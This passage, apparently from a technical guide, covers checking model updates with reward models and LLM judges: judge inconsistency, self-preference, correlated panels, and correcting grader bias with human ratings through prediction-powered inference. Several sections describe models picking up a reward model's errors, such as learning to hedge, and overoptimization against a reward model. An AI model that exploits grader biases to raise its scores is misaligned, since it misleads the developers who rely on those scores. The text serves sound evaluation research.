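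A grader that is independent of the training reward model must still be able to tell good answers from bad ones on the prompts being graded. A grader that chose at random would share no errors with the training reward model, but it would give every update a win rate of about 50%. A panel of LLM judges is useful here only if its members differ in the ways the table lists.

### Updates that never used a reward model

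An update that doesn't use reinforcement learning can still have this problem if a grader's preferences influenced the new weights. Direct preference optimization, for instance, doesn't use a reward model during training, but a reward model or an LLM judge may have chosen the preferred answers, as in Plaut's experiments.

A model can pick up a reward model's preferences without receiving any reward itself, by imitating answers that the reward model scored highly. Before Meta added reinforcement learning to its process, it had the largest Llama 2 model write several answers to each prompt, kept those with the highest reward and fine-tuned the smaller models on them.

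The uncertain assistant could acquire the same problem through its training data. Suppose the developer samples 16 answers to each training question and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the scores are normally distributed, the chosen answer's score will be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average. If quality and error have equal variance, half of that difference is error. The assistant cannot learn accidental errors on single answers, but if the reward model consistently favours words like "possibly", the chosen answers will contain more of them and the assistant will learn to use them more. The same reward model will then score this habit as an improvement.

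A reward model's errors can also affect the choice among finished models. A developer who trains ten versions without using any grader in training, then releases the one with the highest reward, has selected partly for that reward model's errors. Testing on new prompts removes the luck from the old prompts, but not the reward model's consistent bias toward one version's style. The final comparison should therefore use a different grader.

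If people wrote the target answers and the developer used no grader to select the data or the model, grading with any reasonably accurate reward model avoids this problem. The reward model may still score hedged answers higher, and the update may still have made answers more hedged. But that would be an ordinary bias, which the developer can check for by testing the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in their hedging.

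## How much the result depends on the choice of grader

Even a grader that wasn't used in training is only one of many the developer could have picked. In the running example, three graders gave the uncertain assistant three different win rates. The result can change if the developer runs the same grader again, rewords its instructions, replaces it with another grader of the same kind, or switches from a reward model to an LLM judge.

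For each of these changes it helps to measure two things. Let vᵢ be the outcome on prompt i, with 1 for a win by the updated model, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and let vᵢ′ be the outcome after the change. The win rate then moves by

(1/n) Σ (vᵢ′ − vᵢ),

while the share of prompts on which vᵢ′ differs from vᵢ shows how many verdicts changed. Two graders can report the same win rate and still disagree about which answers got worse.

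### The same grader run again

A reward model computes its score without sampling, so rerunning it on the same answers should give the same scores apart from rounding errors. An LLM judge's verdicts can change between runs, even at temperature zero.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured this with four judges on one cloud platform. Ten models answered each prompt once, and each judge compared the same answers ten times with a reference model's answers. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts on the same pair of answers.

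| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |

All the flips came from a minority of comparisons. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those, any two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which gives the 4.9% overall rate in the table. For every judge, two runs disagreed between 34% and 40% of the time on the comparisons where its verdict changed, so the judges differed mainly in how many such comparisons they had.

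The flips mostly cancelled out in the overall results. Gemini put the same models in its top three and top five in all ten runs, and no model switched between beating the reference model and losing to it. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs, but no model switched between winning and losing there either.

Ayyagari also compared the judges' noise with the uncertainty from using a limited set of prompts. On Arena-Hard, even a perfectly repeatable judge would have left five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking too close to rank with confidence. The judges' noise added at most one more pair. A developer who can pay for more verdicts should therefore usually get them on new prompts.

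A judge can give consistent verdicts and still grade poorly. *RAR²* (2026) used an LLM judge to check answers against expert-written criteria. Making the judge always choose its most probable next token made its verdicts more consistent but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

### New instructions for the same judge

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept 500 Arena-Hard prompts and two models' answers fixed and varied only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. The eight versions of the instructions covered every combination of three choices: whether they used the benchmark's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, whether they asked for reasoning before the verdict, and whether they described the task as coding assistance. GPT-4.1 judged every pair of answers in both orders, and Yorke ran each version at least twice. A score of 50 means the two models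 are equal.

| Change from the standard instructions | Change in average score | Prompts with a new outcome | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a rerun | about 1 point | 21.2% | none |
| Coding description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The last column separates the effect of the instructions from the judge's ordinary noise. It subtracts the average of the two versions' own rerun rates. The version without reasoning changed only 5.6% of its outcomes when repeated, so its excess is

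41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) / 2 = 28.2 points.

In the plain rerun, 105 prompts changed outcome between the first two runs, but the average score moved by only about a point because 56 changed in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. A developer who lists negative flips from a single run of such a judge will include many that would not recur in a second run.

GPT-4.1's outcomes changed on rerun about four times as often as Gemini's did in Ayyagari's experiment, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Yorke averaged two verdicts on a five-point scale for each prompt, so an outcome could change in more ways. Yorke also compared two nearly equal models, whereas Ayyagari's reference models dated from 2023, and newer models probably beat them easily on many prompts.

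The version without reasoning changed the results most, mainly because GPT-4.1 called more ties. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while only 4% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The average score still fell from 53.5 to 49.4, turning a small lead into a very small deficit. Yorke's shorter instructions also left out the requests to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

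Both sets of criteria that Yorke tried are defensible, and so are many others. For the uncertain assistant, telling the grader to put accuracy first might favour hedged answers, while telling it to value concise answers might count against them. The developer should settle the wording of the criteria before seeing any results, then test one or two reasonable alternatives.

### A different LLM judge

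Judges grade differently, so replacing one changes more outcomes than noise alone would. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average score moved by only 0.2 points, but 38.3% of prompts changed outcome, 19 percentage points more than in a rerun. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35% of outcomes and lowered the average score by 4 points.

Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one seemed likely to rank higher, for example because it was the newer release or the developer's more expensive product. Twelve of the expected orderings held in all ten of Gemini's runs. Only eight held in every run of every judge that evaluated them. The seven failures had different causes:

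| What happened | Orderings |
|---|---|
| Different judges favoured different models | 3 |
| The judges agreed on the winner overall, but some runs reversed it | 2 |
| Every judge favoured the model expected to lose | 2 |

Requiring all runs to agree is strict. If each judge's most frequent result counts instead, ten of the 15 orderings hold.

Absolute ratings depend on the judge even more directly. On MT-Bench, where the judges rated single answers from 1 to 10, Sonnet 4.6 gave the ten models an average of 7.6 and Gemini gave them 9.6. A developer who compares old ratings of the baseline with a new judge's ratings of the updated model could mistake the difference between judges for an effect of the update, so the same judge needs to rate both models. A new release of a judge counts as a new judge, because Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ordered about five of the 45 pairs of models differently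 on Arena-Hard.

These comparisons show that judges differ, but not which one is closer to people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges evaluate 4,000 pairs of answers on which Chatbot Arena users had already voted. The answers came from nine models. The researchers compared each judge's ranking with the users' ranking by Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

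Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The last two columns cover the 23 model pairs with a statistically clear winner in the human votes.

| Judge | τ with the human ranking | Clear winners named | Same as the human winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
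| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of the five | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

With nine models there are 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means that two pairs are in the opposite order, and a τ of 0.17 means that 15 are. Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8 before collecting the verdicts, but it was 0.67.

The two larger Claude models matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku. They may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, so this does not prove that they judged worse. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which could explain its poor result.

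Collecting more verdicts did not make up for a judge's poor agreement with humans. Haiku and Flash-Lite usually needed only 25 verdicts to reliably pick the same winner of a pair as humans did. Luna failed to do so on 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

### What agreement between two judges adds

A developer without human ratings may repeat the comparison with another company's judge and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. A single judge's clear conclusions matched the human winner 80% of the time on average, compared with 90% when two judges agreed.

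All of that improvement came from pairs of graders that included Luna. Luna alone was right in seven of its 14 conclusions. Haiku agreed with eight of the 14, including all seven correct ones, so requiring its agreement removed six of Luna's seven mistakes. Requiring Flash-Lite's agreement instead gave the same result. But Haiku alone was right in 22 of its 23 conclusions, and someone already using it would have lost 15 of them by also requiring Luna's agreement. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including the one that both got wrong, so combining them changed nothing.

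A simple formula shows why a poor judge adds so little. If two judges pick the right winner with probabilities p and q, and their errors are independent, the probability that they are right when they agree is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If one judge guesses at random, q is ½ and the formula reduces to p, so requiring the two judges to agree discards about half of the good judge's conclusions and leaves the rest exactly as reliable as before. Two independent judges that are each right 96% of the time would be right 99.8% of the time when they agree, but real judges often make the same mistakes.

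Disagreement between two judges is more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. Two judges may agree because both are good or because they share a bias, and their verdicts alone do not show which.

### Self-preference

One source of bias is that LLM judges tend to favour their own answers. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026), by Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, found that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose them. The comparison with humans is needed because a judge may favour its own answers when they are better, which is not bias. Han and Kim report that twelve models judged 1,460 English conversations for this analysis, and that most also favoured answers from other models in their own family.

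Han and Kim's own results were more mixed, and they show that a judge's maker is a poor guide to which company's models it favours. Relative to human voters, Flash-Lite favoured Google's models over other companies' models by 19 points, Opus favoured Anthropic's by 17 and Sonnet by 13. Haiku, also from Anthropic, was biased against Anthropic's models by 14 points. Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but scored Anthropic's 25 points higher than the voters did.

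A before-and-after check compares answers from two versions of one model, so a grader's preference for that model's family should largely cancel out. Using the baseline as the grader is riskier, because it then compares its own answer with one that the update may have made less like its own.

The cancellation can also fail if the update used answers written by another model. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour models trained on data from a related model. If a Claude model wrote the target answers for the uncertain assistant, a Claude judge might favour the updated version because it now writes more like Claude. A judge from another model family would be safer.

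### Panels of judges

A panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of φ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

Independent judges would have an average error with variance σ²/k, so the panel is worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. They classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges joined, the total could never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

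The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. A panel of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy, and other standard ways of combining them, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one with independent errors.

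Sentence classification is very different from judging helpfulness, but Kohli found almost the same effective number, 2.0, on pairs of answers from RewardBench. For tasks in which an AI operates a computer, *OSReward* (2026) likewise concludes that adding judges cannot replace using a better one.

A panel still has some value, mainly as protection against choosing a poor judge, because a developer without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. On the first dataset, the nine judges individually averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel beat a randomly chosen member by 4.5 points on average.

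Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. In the Arena analysis, the human voter agreed with only 60.6% of the twelve judges' unanimous verdicts. Some of this disagreement must come from noise in single votes. Han and Kim found that Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons in which none of them called a tie, against 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. But a careless vote puts every good judge in disagreement with the voter at once, so this excess does not measure the judges' shared bias alone. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models in an ensemble can share errors too.

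### A different reward model

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how three reward models ranked ten answers by Qwen3-8B to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM ordered 31.0% of answer pairs differently from one Skywork reward model and 40.3% differently from another. Its top answer matched the first Skywork model's on 35.7% of prompts and the second's on 19.7%, compared with 10% expected by chance.

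When two reward models disagree about a pair in which one answer is really better, exactly one of them is wrong. With 40.3% disagreement, their error rates add up to at least 40.3%, so at least one of the models is wrong on at least a fifth of the pairs. All ten answers came from the same model, so they were probably about as similar as the answers compared in a before-and-after check.

The researchers used the reward models to steer a language model while it wrote, without changing its weights. They then tested whether their improved steering method still beat the standard one when another reward model graded the answers:

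| Steered by | Graded by | Standard method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Llama | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Skywork-Qwen | Skywork-Qwen | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | −4.58 | −4.52 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |

The improved method won every time, although the sizes of its leads are hard to compare across different reward scales. A simple alternative method scored 0.01 above the standard one with Skywork-Qwen but 0.02 below it with UltraRM, though this reversal may be only noise. Reward models can thus disagree about many individual answers and still agree on which method is better on average. The clearest reversals between reward models come from overoptimization, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

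Disagreements can also help a developer decide which answers to read. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, put the scores of ten reward models on a common scale and searched for the pairs of answers on which two of them differed most. For reward models A and B, they looked for large values of

|[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|.

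Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which answer was better. It agreed with the best reward model on 91.6% of that model's disputed pairs and with the worst on 24.9%. The ten figures average 50%, as expected when one of two opposed reward models is right on each pair, so they don't measure accuracy on ordinary prompts. The worst was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that does much better on RewardBench 2. In an update check, y₁ and y₂ would be the updated model's answer and the baseline's, and reading the 20 most disputed pairs would quickly show what the two graders disagree about.

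### From a reward model to an LLM judge

A developer can tell an LLM judge to ignore length or tone, and it will comply to some extent, but a reward model can't be instructed this way. The LLM judge is also noisier. It often calls ties, while a reward model rarely produces one, so part of a gap between their win rates may come from the format of their verdicts.

The running example illustrates this. The pointwise judge tied on 300 of the 500 prompts, and the reward model on none, so their outcomes differ by at least half a win on 60% of the prompts. The standard error of the difference between their win rates is then at least

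√(0.60 × 0.25) / √500 = 1.7 points.

The gap between the reward model's 46% and the judge's 49% is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that the graders' preferences differ. For a fairer comparison, the developer could count the reward model's smallest score differences as ties until it has as many ties as the judge.

Wang and colleagues report a case in which the two kinds of grader contradicted each other. As they steered Qwen3-8B more strongly towards high reward, the average reward rose. But GPT-4 judged the steered answers at least as good as the original model's less than 40% of the time. That figure includes ties, so the win rate was also below 40%. Limiting the reward for any one token lowered the overall reward but raised GPT-4's ratings.

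The reward model in that experiment was also used for the steering, so overoptimization is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than a general difference between reward models and LLM judges. When optimization was mild, the two kinds of grader agreed. Reward models and GPT-4 also agreed on the direction of change, but not its size, for Llama 2 and for the update in *FlipGuard*.

### Similar versions instead of different systems

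Most of this evidence comes from ranking different systems, while a before-and-after check compares two versions of one model. Because the two versions share most of their style, a grader's preference for that style cancels out, so the gap between two graders' win rates should usually be smaller than when ranking different systems.

The direction of the result is nevertheless more fragile. As a rough approximation, a grader's win rate is

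50% + effect of the change in quality + effect of the change in style,

where the last term depends on the grader's tastes. Two graders will point in opposite directions if this term outweighs the change in quality for one of them. Narrow training often changes quality only slightly but gives many answers the same new feature. Suppose uncertainty training costs two points in quality. A grader that rewards hedging with five points would report 53%, and one that penalises it by three would report 45%.

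Small differences also leave more prompts close to a tie, where verdicts are least stable. When Yorke simply reran GPT-4.1, 43.4% of tied prompts changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest winners. Two of the expected orderings that failed in Ayyagari's test each compared successive releases from the same developer. The judges disagreed about whether Claude Opus 4.5 ranked above Opus 4.1, and Gemini reversed its ranking of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B in four of ten runs.

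The best judges did well partly because the comparisons were easier. Haiku and Flash-Lite matched people on 22 of 23 pairs of models, but people preferred one model in each of those pairs by at least 60% to 40%. Han and Kim left ten closer pairs out of that count, and many updates would produce pairs at least as close. The reversals in *Don't Walk the Line* after a change of judge are more direct evidence, because that paper compared each fine-tuned model with its own baseline.

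Almost any reasonable grader should detect a severe loss, such as the collapse to one-sentence answers after biomedical training. When the change is small, the choice of grader can determine whether the update passes. Suppose the developer of the uncertain assistant requires the lower end of the win rate's 90% interval to be above 45%. The lower end is about 42% for the reward model, 44% for the pairwise judge and 47% for the pointwise judge, so the update passes only with the pointwise judge. That judge's many ties pull the win rate towards 50% and narrow the interval. The developer should therefore choose the main grader before seeing the results, and treat a pass that depends on that choice as unresolved.

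## Correcting the grader with a sample of human ratings

If no available grader seems trustworthy, the developer can have people rate the answers to a small random sample of prompts and use the ratings to correct the grader's result. This removes the grader's bias, which grading more prompts cannot do.

### Noise and bias

Let gᵢ be the grader's score for the updated model's answer to prompt i minus its score for the baseline's answer, and let hᵢ be the same difference in human ratings. The grader's average over N prompts is

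ḡ = θ + β + noise.

θ is the average human difference over all requests of interest, and β is the bias, the average of gᵢ − hᵢ over those requests. The noise comes from the choice of prompts and shrinks as N grows, but the bias does not. This is probably why the verdicts of three of the judges tested by Han and Kim did not converge to the human verdict for a quarter or more of the model pairs. Bias that affects both models equally cancels in gᵢ, so it is not part of β.

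A judge's random errors can do little harm to its ranking of models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) simulated a judge that gave the right answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and a random wrong answer to the rest, and it still ranked models almost perfectly. When they used answers from Llama 3 70B as the key instead, the ranking of ten leading models was badly scrambled. Llama 3 70B gets 79% of the questions right, but its mistakes lowered some models' scores more than others'.

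A biased grader also gives misleading confidence intervals. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used an LLM judge to compare translation systems. The judge's 95% intervals were very narrow but contained the difference found by human raters only about 30% of the time.

### The correction step by step

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any expensive measurement that a machine can predict cheaply, and they trace its simplest form to the difference estimator used in survey sampling. For an update check it has three steps:

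1. Draw N prompts at random, have the grader score both models' answers, and average the differences to get ḡ_N.
2. Draw n further prompts from the same source. Have both the grader and people score the answers, which gives the averages ḡ_n and h̄_n.
3. Add the average gap between people and the grader to the first average:

θ̂ = ḡ_N + (h̄_n − ḡ_n).

The first term is θ + β on average and the bracket is −β, so the bias cancels.

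Say the developer of the uncertain assistant has a pointwise judge rate answers to 5,000 prompts from 1 to 10, and the updated model scores 0.20 points higher on average. On another 200 prompts the judge reports a gain of 0.22, but people rating the same answers on the same scale report only 0.05. The corrected estimate is

θ̂ = 0.20 + (0.05 − 0.22) = +0.03.

The method doesn't require an accurate grader, but it assumes that both sets of prompts are independent random samples of the same requests. If people rated only the 200 prompts that looked most interesting, the gap between their ratings and the grader's would describe only those prompts, not the other 5,000. The developer must also finalize the grader before comparing it with the human ratings. Rewriting its instructions until it matches those 200 ratings will make the gap look smaller than it is on other prompts.

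The two terms come from separate prompts, so their variances add:

SE = √(s_g² / N + s_gap² / n),

where s_g is the standard deviation of the grader's differences and s_gap that of the gaps hᵢ − gᵢ. If gᵢ and hᵢ each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the gaps have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The standard error is then √(1/5,000 + 1/200), or 0.072, and the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.17. The grader's apparent improvement could be no improvement at all.

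The 200 human ratings alone would have given a standard error of 0.071. The correction removed the grader's bias, but the 5,000 graded prompts did not make the result more precise, because the grader's scores were weighted too heavily.

### How many human ratings the grader saves

A weight λ on the grader solves this problem:

θ̂ = h̄_n + λ(ḡ_N − ḡ_n).

With λ = 0 this is the human average alone, and with λ = 1 it is the estimate above. In the example, the bracket is 0.20 − 0.22 = −0.02. The grader's scores suggest that the 200 rated prompts happened to suit the updated model slightly better than usual, and λ sets how much to lower the human average to correct for this.

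With unlimited graded prompts, ḡ_N has no noise, so the variance of the estimate is

(σ_h² − 2λρσ_hσ_g + λ²σ_g²) / n,

where σ_h and σ_g are the standard deviations of hᵢ and gᵢ, and ρ is their correlation. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = ρσ_h/σ_g. Substituting this back leaves

σ_h²(1 − ρ²) / n.

The mean of n human ratings alone has a variance of σ_h²/n, and using the grader multiplies this by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 0.75, so 150 rated prompts are as informative as 200 without the grader. The grader reduces the number of ratings needed by only 9% at a correlation of 0.3, but by 81% at 0.9.

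When N is limited, the best λ is smaller by a factor of 1 + n/N, which makes it 0.48 in the example. The results compare as follows:

| Estimate | Average change | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 5,000 prompts | +0.20 | 0.014 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| People alone, 200 prompts | +0.05 | 0.071 | −0.09 to 0.19 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | +0.03 | 0.072 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.48 | +0.04 | 0.062 | −0.08 to 0.16 |

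The developer cannot claim that the update made answers better. The update would still pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.10 points, because the lower bound, 0.04 − 1.645 × 0.062, is about −0.06, which is above −0.10. Grading a million prompts instead of 5,000 would barely change the standard error, so any remaining money should go to human ratings.

The weight also makes the units irrelevant, so a reward model with an arbitrary scale can replace the judge. Its usefulness depends on how well its score differences correlate with the human ones on the same prompts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi propose choosing graders by the square of this correlation, since it gives the share of human ratings saved.

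Tests of the method used six translation datasets, with 20 to 200 human-rated texts and 800 more that only the grader scored. With the same biased grader as before, the corrected 95% intervals contained the human result close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone. Giving the two systems different texts instead of the same ones raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

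In simulations with few human ratings, the usual significance test too often found differences that do not exist. The proposed alternative is a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of randomly chosen differences to see how large a result chance alone would produce. This test requires the differences to be spread symmetrically around their average.

Current judges may save fewer human ratings than one would hope. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes on 68% of 5,360 chatbot comparisons. If people and the judge both split their votes about evenly between two models and never call a tie, an agreement rate of a means their votes have a correlation of 2a − 1. At 68% agreement, the correlation is about 0.37, and using the judge saves about 13% of the human ratings. Saving half would require 85% agreement, which is more than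 people usually reach with each other.

### When a judge can save at most half

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save when it is no better than the model it evaluates. Each answer is either good or bad, and b is the share of the model's answers that are good. The judge labels each answer good or bad, and its agreement is the share of its labels that are correct. If the agreement is at least 50% but no higher than b, ρ² is at most ½, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it grades.

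High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. For example, if 900 of 1,000 answers are good and a judge rejects all 100 bad answers plus 100 good ones, its agreement with the true labels is 90%. Its correlation with them is 0.67, which reduces the number of human labels needed by 44%. A judge that approved every answer would also have 90% agreement, but it would not reduce the number of labels needed at all.

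The proof covers every unbiased way of combining the two kinds of label, if people label a uniform random sample and the method uses only the labels, not the content of the prompts. For judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. The limit loosens as the judge improves, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the human labels.

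In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, yes-or-no judgements cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The savings were often far smaller, especially on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities increased the savings, and the reduction also slightly exceeded half when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B.

The theorem applies to a before-and-after check if people rate each of the updated model's answers as acceptable or not and accept most of them. It does not apply to a win rate near 50%, because b is then about 50% and any judge better than chance exceeds it. The factor 1 − ρ² still applies in that case, and at 68% agreement it sets a tighter limit than the theorem does.

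Later work has mostly tried to make better use of the limited human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) divides the items into groups and has people rate a larger share where the judge is less reliable. For the uncertain assistant, half the prompts might be factual questions, with a correlation of 0.2, and the other half messages, with a correlation of 0.9. If the human differences vary equally in both groups, about 69% of the ratings should go to the factual questions. This split needs about 13% fewer ratings than an even one for the same precision. The developer must then correct each group separately and average the two results, weighted by each group's share of all requests, or the factual questions will count too much.

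*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies conditions under which a corrected judge gives more precise results than human ratings alone. This is compatible with the theorem, which limits how many human ratings a judge can save but still allows some saving.

### Why the correction needs both models' answers

A correction for the grader's bias that is measured only on the baseline's answers fails if a later update changes how often the model gives the kind of answer the grader misjudges. Suppose the grader scores every hedged answer half a point too high. The baseline hedges on 2% of prompts, so its average is 0.01 too high. The updated model hedges on 36%, so its average is 0.18 too high. Applying the baseline's correction would subtract 0.01 from both averages and leave the false gain of 0.17 in place.

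Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If these are the same for both models, the true difference in accuracy is the difference in acceptance rates divided by

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

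A judge that guesses has a J of 0, so with a poor judge the division greatly magnifies any error.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Prediction-powered inference with human-verified labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7.

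The shared correction can also mislead when two models are nearly equal, as a baseline and its updated version often are. Gemma and Qwen were practically tied on maths questions, but the correction still put Qwen clearly ahead, even though the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models.

A developer who wants to reuse an old correction can test it first. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one model's answers to fit a correction that predicts a reference label from a cheap judge's score. For each other model, they then checked on a small sample whether the predictions were right on average. Three variants passed, including one with a different prompt. A deliberately unhelpful one failed because the predictions for its answers were 0.31 too high on average.

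The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment does not show how well corrections based on human ratings carry over. Passing the test also shows only that the errors roughly cancel on average, so the predictions could still be too high for factual questions and too low for emails. Having people rate both models' answers to the same 200 prompts costs more but makes this test unnecessary.

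### Errors in the human ratings

Part of the variation in hᵢ comes from disagreement between raters. If that disagreement accounts for half of the variance, even a grader that perfectly predicted the average rater would have a ρ² of ½ and reduce the number of ratings needed by only half. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) similarly proves that, as long as human preferences are noisy, a developer who gradually stops asking people about a pair of models cannot estimate their win rate with the usual precision, even with a fixed LLM judge.

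The standard error already includes disagreement among raters if their errors are independent across prompts, but the errors may be correlated. If four people each rate 50 prompts and one dislikes hedging, that person's taste affects a quarter of the sample. Assigning prompts to raters at random and clustering standard errors by rater help, although four raters are too few to measure such differences well.

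Errors that most raters share are more serious, because the correction treats the average human rating as the truth. If raters enjoy flattery, the corrected result will favour it too. The correction can also make a good grader's results less accurate. Suppose an LLM judge gives the updated model lower scores for wrong boiling times that the raters miss. The correction will treat the lower scores as bias and remove them.

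For factual prompts, it may therefore be better to have experts check 50 answers carefully than to have crowdworkers rate 200 quickly. The developer can also use both, with the crowdworkers' ratings as gᵢ and the experts' as hᵢ, because the method works for any cheap rating, even a biased one. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit then applies to the crowdworkers too.
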